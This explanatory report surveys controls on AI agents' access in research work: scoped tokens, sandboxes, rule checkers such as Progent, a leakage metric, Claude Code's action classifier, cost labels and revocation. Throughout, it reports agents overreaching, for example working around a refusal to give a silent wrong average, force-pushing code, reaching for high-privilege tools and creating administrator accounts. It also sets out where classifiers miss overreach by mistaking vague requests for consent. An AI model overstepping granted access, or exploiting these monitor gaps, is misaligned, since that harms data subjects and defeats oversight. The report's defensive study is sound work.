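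Better predictions would not solve the main problem, which is that people often share more than a task needs. In the study, 97% of participants did so at least once. When participants mistakenly thought that unneeded data was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A system that learns from their answers will learn this habit. In research, the data also usually concerns other people, so the researcher's willingness to share it does not settle whether an agent may have it. Predictions could reasonably be used to decide which requests to ask about, but they should never add a permission outside R or A.

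### When the script needs a third resource

Suppose the agent starts on the averages at 10:00 with the two permissions in its token. At 10:20 its script fails. The dataset records missing blood pressure readings as 999, and the function that removes these values is in the repository with the analysis code. The researcher had assumed that the agent could read that repository, but the grant did not include it because nobody had thought the task would need it.

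A refusal message is useful when it shows the researcher exactly which permissions are missing. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent already has from those it needs and displays the rest. Here the message would show that the agent needs permission to read one file in the analysis repository. The researcher may read the file and the university lets this agent read repositories, so the only remaining question is whether the agent needs it. The researcher agrees that the script needs the function, and the authorisation server issues a second token for that file, also valid until 11:00. The agent can now reach three resources, all of which the researcher knows about.

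If the agent had requested a second restricted dataset instead, the server would have refused without prompting the researcher, because the university had registered this agent for only one study. The researcher could apply to change the registration, but could not change it by clicking "allow" during the task.

The Model Context Protocol recommends the same general approach, starting with minimal access and requesting more when needed. Parkinson and colleagues call their version elastic least privilege. An agent's authority can grow during a task, but permission for actions with greater consequences should be harder to obtain. For example, reading one more code file might need a click, while deleting a dataset might need a second person's approval.

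A refusal can also lead to a wrong result if the agent works around it. Suppose 95 patients have an average blood pressure of 120 and another five have missing readings, recorded as 999. If the agent cannot read the function that handles missing values and averages the raw numbers, it gets (95 × 120 + 5 × 999) ÷ 100, or about 164, with no error message. AC4A can instruct the agent either to ask for missing permissions or to suggest a way around them. For research, it is safer to have the agent stop and ask.

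### What narrow access costs

Narrow grants will sometimes block useful work, and people who are blocked too often may go back to sharing their own accounts with agents. Zhang and colleagues note that people tend to avoid or disable burdensome security measures. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy registration procedures encourage people to run agents without telling anyone, and they want the approved route to be easier than the unapproved one.

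MiniScope added only 1–6% to the time an agent took, excluding the time users spent answering questions. For tasks that involved several services, the total time rose from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, compared with 20.5 seconds when a language model chose the scopes. PAuth's translation step cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task, although each service involved has to pay for its own translation.

Interruptions are a larger drawback. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Wrong refusals are harder to compare because few of the tests measured them. When requests were clear, PAuth refused nothing it should have allowed, but it interrupted 29 of the 100 tasks in their original wording. The prediction system would have refused 14.8% of the requests that participants allowed. Sharma and Grossman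 did not measure refusals, delays or prompts.

These figures suggest that automation could greatly reduce the time researchers spend narrowing an agent's access. In the earlier invented example, limiting access by hand for 200 tasks took about 33 hours a year. If a system worked out the limits and asked the researcher one question on 18–60% of the tasks, the researcher would answer 36 to 120 questions, which would take two hours at most at one minute each. Research tasks are longer and less predictable than handling email, so the real number could be higher, and the organisation would also have to set up and maintain the system.

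Two hours is still more than the one hour this researcher could expect to save personally, so the organisation has a reason to make narrow access the default and pay for the set-up.

None of these tests gave people the chance to abandon the controls during months of real work, so they don't show how many would. Surapani and colleagues argue that evaluations should report wrong refusals, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented. An organisation could start by recording how often researchers overturn a refusal and how long they wait. If the same harmless file causes a refusal every week, it probably belongs in the standard grant for that task.

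## Restricting and checking an agent while it works

Permissions that fit a task when it starts may not fit it later. The agent calculating averages needed a file that nobody had expected, and a follow-up request would change its needs again. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the secure response to a new request is to clear everything the agent has read and work out its permissions again, but the agent then loses what it has learned. If it keeps that material, the system has to set new permissions while text from outside sources may be influencing the agent.

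A permitted action can also be right in one task and wrong in another. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of sending email, which is fine if the user asked the agent to update Alice but not if the user asked for a summary of unread messages. Similarly, the agent needs permission to write to the output folder to save its averages, but that permission would also let it save a copy of the patient records there. An organisation therefore needs controls that act during the task as well as before it.

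### Sandboxes for files and network traffic

A sandbox limits which folders an agent's commands can read, which they can change and which internet addresses they can contact. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold whatever the model outputs. For the averages task, the sandbox could allow access to only the dataset, the analysis code, the output folder and the data server. A command that tried to open an old key in the home directory or upload a file to a public website would then fail. Claude Code's built-in sandbox needs extra settings for this, because by default it restricts writing much more than reading.

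Anthropic presents its sandbox as one of two ways to avoid constant prompts. The other is to switch off permission checks. A command that cannot leave the sandbox does not need approval, so the user decides only about the exceptions. In an invented example, an agent runs 100 commands and 90 stay within the limits, so the researcher answers ten prompts instead of 100 and can give each more attention. The real saving depends on how well the limits fit the work. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) also warns that sandboxes may block legitimate work that needs broader access.

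Sandboxes are also coarse. A sandbox that allows connections to GitHub usually does not distinguish private repositories from public ones. At PocketOS, blocking connections to Railway would have prevented the deletion, but the agent may have needed Railway for its work in the staging environment. A connector that runs on another company's servers is outside the sandbox.

### Following one call through a rule

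Progent checks every tool call against written rules, which can refer to the details of the call as well as to the tool. One of its rules, in plain words, is:

> Allow `send_slack_msg` when `to` is `alice`.

Slack is a workplace messaging service, and `alice` is the user's name on it. In the example behind this rule, the user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. At first the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account, so a language model proposes rules for reading emails, looking up the user's Slack name and sending Slack messages. Once the agent has looked up the name, the model narrows the rule for sending messages to the one shown above.

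When the agent tries to send the summary to `alice`, Progent checks its rules for `send_slack_msg`, starting with any that forbid calls. None forbids this one, and a rule allows messages to `alice`, so the message is sent. If the agent had instead tried to send the summary to a shared channel because it thought the whole team would find it useful, no rule would have matched. Progent blocks such calls by default and explains why, so the agent can try another approach.

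A language model writes the rules, so they can be wrong. To limit the damage, Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each new set of rules with the old one. If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, a new set P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any update that allows something the old rules did not is an expansion and needs approval. In the example, adding the three tools was an expansion, but limiting messages to `alice` was not. In one set of tests, only 6% of updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review.

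Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent, even when the system approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded. On a second benchmark, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

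These figures measure resistance to attackers. An attacker's instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger is unrelated to the user's task, so a model writing rules for that task has no reason to allow it. Overreach usually serves the task, so the model might well permit it. The remaining failures on the second benchmark support this concern, since most involved tools that closely resembled legitimate ones and seemed related to the request. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that users may approve expansions they should refuse, or give ambiguous instructions that lead to overly broad rules.

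Progent offers some protection against this because an organisation can write fixed rules that take priority over the ones the model generates. A university could forbid every call that names a second study's dataset, and the researcher could not remove that rule by approving an expansion.

### Other rules on tools, skills and data flows

Someone has to know what tools an agent has before rules can cover them. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts by listing these tools. It searches the agent's code, then runs the agent to confirm what each tool does. Across 500 test configurations, it missed 0.3% of the tools and listed none that didn't exist. Such a list could reveal unforeseen access that came with a forgotten connector.

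AgenTRIM then labels each tool as low or high risk. When the agent proposes only low-risk calls, all the low-risk tools remain available. When it proposes only high-risk calls, it gets just those tools, and a second model must approve each call. If a step mixes the two, the high-risk calls must wait. With AgenTRIM, the agent takes about 1.85 times as long and costs about twice as much to run.

By default, tools that change something are labelled high risk and tools that only read are labelled low risk. This works for bank transfers but not for restricted data, because a tool that opens a second study's records would stay available throughout. An institution would have to relabel that tool as high risk.

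Betser and colleagues mainly tested AgenTRIM against planted instructions, but one experiment had no attacker. It used 1,000 requests under rules that required a safety tool to accompany certain actions. AgenTRIM never took such an action without the safety tool, and left the action undone when the tool was unavailable. An ordinary agent with the safety tools also broke no rules, but only 15% of its calls to them were necessary. This experiment is better evidence about honest mistakes than the attack tests are, though it covered only three simple rules.

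SkillScope, by Wu and colleagues, checks skills rather than live calls for excess actions. It maps the steps in a skill's instructions and code, generates tasks the skill might serve, and reruns each task without the suspicious step.

Steps often look more suspicious than they are. SkillScope flagged 8,328 skills but confirmed excess actions in only 6,590 of them. Because another user may need a step, SkillScope keeps it but makes it run only when the request calls for it. In tests this reduced excess actions by 88.56%, and every legitimate task still finished. The results are relevant to accidents because SkillScope covers careless developers as well as hostile ones. But it can only repair actions that a skill contains, so actions that the agent improvises need another control.

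Under mandatory access control, the organisation sets access rules that users cannot override. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called SEAgent. It gives every agent, tool and database fixed labels and records how information moves between them. The organisation's rules then allow a path, block it or require the user's consent. For example, a university could label a dataset "restricted" and an email tool "external", and block any path from the first to the second. The agent could still read the dataset and send other emails. This addresses the dangerous combination of connectors that arises when a researcher adds them one at a time.

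SEAgent stopped every attack in its tests and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. However, Ji and colleagues explicitly assume that agents exceed their permissions only when hostile input prompts them to. The university's rule would also block an email that an agent tried to send without such input, but the tests don't show how often SEAgent's rules would cover what overeager agents do.

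### Excess access that attack tests miss

A defence can pass an attack test simply because the agent never attempted the harmful call. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must read a landlord's notice and update a rent payment. A planted instruction asks it to redirect a different payment. If the agent ignores the instruction, the attack fails, even if the defence would have let the payment through. The access then remains open, and an overeager agent could use it by mistake.

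Ajar therefore presents the defence with calls that the task does not need and records which ones it would allow. Each call has a weight w, from 1 for reading something within the user's own account to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. The score for open access is

leakage = (total w of unneeded calls allowed) ÷ (total w of unneeded calls offered)

Suppose a task does not need a balance check (weight 1) or a payment to an unknown account (weight 27). A defence that allows only the check has a leakage of 1 ÷ 28, or about 4%, while one that allows only the payment has a leakage of 27 ÷ 28, or about 96%. Ajar also measures how many necessary calls get through, because a defence that refused every call would have zero leakage.

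Sharma and colleagues applied this to five defences, including Progent, AC4A and Claude Code's auto mode. The defences varied widely in how much access they left open, and neither the attack success rate nor the share of tasks completed predicted how much. Two defences differed by less than 0.009 in leakage but by 37 percentage points in tasks completed. One defence had low leakage partly because it refused calls that were authorised for its tasks.

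The weights suit everyday office work better than research. Under them, reading counts as minor and reversible, but a university can't undo the disclosure of patient records to a model provider. The university could use the same method with a much higher weight for reading restricted data.

### A second model that judges each action

Nobody can write a rule for every command an agent might produce. Claude Code's auto mode instead uses a second model, a classifier, to compare the agent's actions with what the user asked for. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence the classifier's decision, and tool results because they may contain hostile instructions.

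Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and searching files skip the classifier because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder skip it because they are easy to undo. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If that decision is to block, the classifier reasons about the action before making a final decision.

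In March 2026 Anthropic reported the results of this process on 10,000 actions by agents its employees were using. The quick decision alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, but the full process blocked 0.4%. A wrong refusal causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task.

The classifier also missed about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%). With so few cases, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. This is still the most direct test of honest overreach among these methods, because the actions came from agents trying to help real users.

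In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), and the agent then tries a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Another user might have approved one similar action earlier without agreeing to any more.

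Whether the user consented to an action is harder to judge than whether the action is dangerous, because the command shows what will be overwritten, while consent depends on how much a vague request covers. A researcher who asks an agent to "get the results to Maria" has agreed to share something, but perhaps not the table of patient records behind the results. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

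In results from August 2026, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of 1,053 testers. This doesn't show that the 17% miss rate has fallen, because those commands were clearly dangerous and unrelated to anything the testers had requested, so judging consent was presumably easy in most cases.

Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. However, people who choose auto mode may give their agents different tasks, and a model graded the sessions.

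Other results from August measure resistance to attackers. In an outside evaluation, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without these safeguards, so the classifier could add little protection. A model that is very good at resisting prompt injection can still go too far when carrying out its user's instructions.

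Anthropic has since added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, even if the user appears to have agreed to them. The classifier therefore does not have to judge consent in the worst cases. It is probabilistic, though, and may still fail to recognise such an action. If it catches each overeager action 83% of the time, independently, it has only about a 16% chance of catching ten out of ten. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

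### Showing the agent what its access costs

The controls so far act after the agent has chosen what to do. In October 2026 Parkinson and colleagues proposed influencing the choice itself. Under elastic least privilege, the software that issues credentials tells the agent what each extra permission would cost, and deducts the cost from a budget for as long as the agent holds the permission. In their example, permission to read has a power of 1, permission to write 3 and administrator permission 9. The basic cost per minute is

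cost = s × (total power of the extra permissions held)

The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as access to untrusted content, sensitive data and an external channel in the same session. It is 1.5 if the agent has already had one of the three and 3 if it has had two. The system always refuses access to the third.

Suppose an agent that has read untrusted content must fix a program in a public repository. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Reading and writing uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12, because writing to a public repository also opens an outside channel. If the agent reads for six minutes to find the fault before requesting permission to write, it uses 6 × 1.5 = 9 units. Repeated requests raise the rate slightly, so the next six minutes use 14 units each, or 84 in total. The agent then gives up both permissions, having used 93 units. Requesting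 both at the start for 20 minutes would have used 240.

The budget limits how long an agent can hold extra access, but an agent can read a confidential table in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend separate approval, or a ban, for any access whose misuse cannot be undone. An accidental leak can happen without untrusted content, so the forbidden combination for restricted research data should contain only the other two properties.

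The proposal included a simulation but did not test whether agents respond to prices. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the idea that same month. It reused the 544 scenarios in which every ordinary tool fails once and then works. Some agents saw a label on each tool, such as "administer, cost 8/10". Others were told to prefer the least privilege and to retry at the same level after a failure. A third group got both the labels and the instruction. The experiment measured how agents use excess access when no attacker is manipulating them.

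The labels reduced early use of powerful tools in seven of the eight models, by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels about response time, which are irrelevant to privilege, did not reduce it in any model. But the privilege labels often only delayed the problem. The model with the largest improvement, Qwen3.5-397B, more often tried all three ordinary tools first, and then used a powerful one anyway. A second attempt with an ordinary tool would have worked. The share of scenarios that agents finished without any powerful tool therefore changed much less:

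| Model | No guidance | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6.4% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Claude usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. This is safe but leaves the task unfinished, so Claude's low figures do not mean that it overreached.

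Labels are easy to add and, unlike training an agent to prefer lower privileges, do not require changing the model. But an agent can ignore them. Even with both labels and instructions, Qwen3.5-397B used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. The experiment also left out the budget and the forbidden combinations, the parts of the proposal that would stop an agent.

### What each method stops after too broad a grant

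Suppose a researcher asks an agent to calculate averages from a restricted dataset. The researcher has also connected an email account and forgotten that the agent can open a second restricted dataset. The agent might open the second dataset to see how someone else handled missing values, or email a table of records to a colleague who isn't approved to see them.

| Method | Opening the second dataset | Emailing the records |
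|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Stopped if the dataset is outside the permitted folders | Stopped if the email passes through the sandbox and the mail server is not on the list |
| Progent | Stopped if the rules limit which data the agent may read | Stopped unless a rule allows it or someone approves an expansion |
| AgenTRIM | Not stopped by default, because reading is low risk | Depends on the second model's judgement |
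| SkillScope | Stopped only if the step comes from a skill it has repaired | Same |
| Mandatory access control | Stopped if the organisation's rules separate the two studies | Stopped if the rules block restricted data from leaving |
| Action classifier | Not checked if the agent uses the built-in file reader | Probably stopped, unless the classifier mistakes a vague request for consent |
| Cost labels alone | Not stopped | Not stopped |

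Most of these methods are better at stopping an agent from sending the email than from reading the records. Their designers mainly wanted to prevent harmful changes, so the methods often let agents read freely. If the records must not reach a model provider, the organisation needs a sandbox or fixed rules that restrict reading.

Both methods depend on someone having listed the dataset, and a researcher who has forgotten about it will not list it. A list of permitted folders works better than a list of forbidden ones, because the agent then cannot reach anything the researcher forgot to list. Alternatively, the dataset's owner can label it restricted once, and the label will apply to every researcher's agent. The classifier is a useful further check on commands and messages that the rules do not cover.

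### Logs and a way to stop the agent

Some overreach will get past all of these controls, so staff need to be able to reconstruct what an agent did. Surapani and colleagues want people to be able to trace each important action to the person who delegated it, confirm that it stayed within that delegation, and contest it afterwards. They found few documented systems that reliably allow all three.

For each tool call, the log should record the researcher and the agent, using a token that names both, along with the task, the requested action, the data or service involved, the permission that applied and the decision. An entry might read: "Study agent 42, for researcher 117, task 9031, requested dataset C, refused, not in task grant." The log should include refusals because several in a row may be the first sign that an agent is trying other routes. It should name the dataset and perhaps give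 the number of rows, but leave out the rows themselves.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish the chain of people and agents that passed on authority from the sources of the text that influenced the action. Investigators need both. The chain shows that researcher 117 started the agent, and the sources might show that the agent requested dataset C after reading a comment in an old script. That would suggest correcting the script, whereas the researcher might need training if they had asked for the dataset themselves.

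Claude Code's auto mode hands decisions back to the user after three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends instead. Ending the program does not cancel the agent's tokens, which sub-agents or scheduled jobs may still be using. Staff should stop those sub-agents and jobs, cancel the tokens issued for the task, and replace any other credentials the agent found. They also need to look for accounts or keys that the agent created, as OpenAI's staff did when they removed 22 administrator accounts.

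Some servers keep accepting a cancelled token for a while, and Parkinson and colleagues point out that requests already under way will also finish. If an agent reads 100 records a second and the server takes 30 seconds to register the cancellation, the agent can read another 3,000 records. An organisation can measure its own delay by starting an agent on dummy data, ordering a stop without warning the staff on duty, and timing how long the server keeps accepting the agent's requests. Someone should then try each cancelled credential to confirm that it fails. The test is worth repeating whenever the organisation adds a service, because the new service may keep its own tokens.
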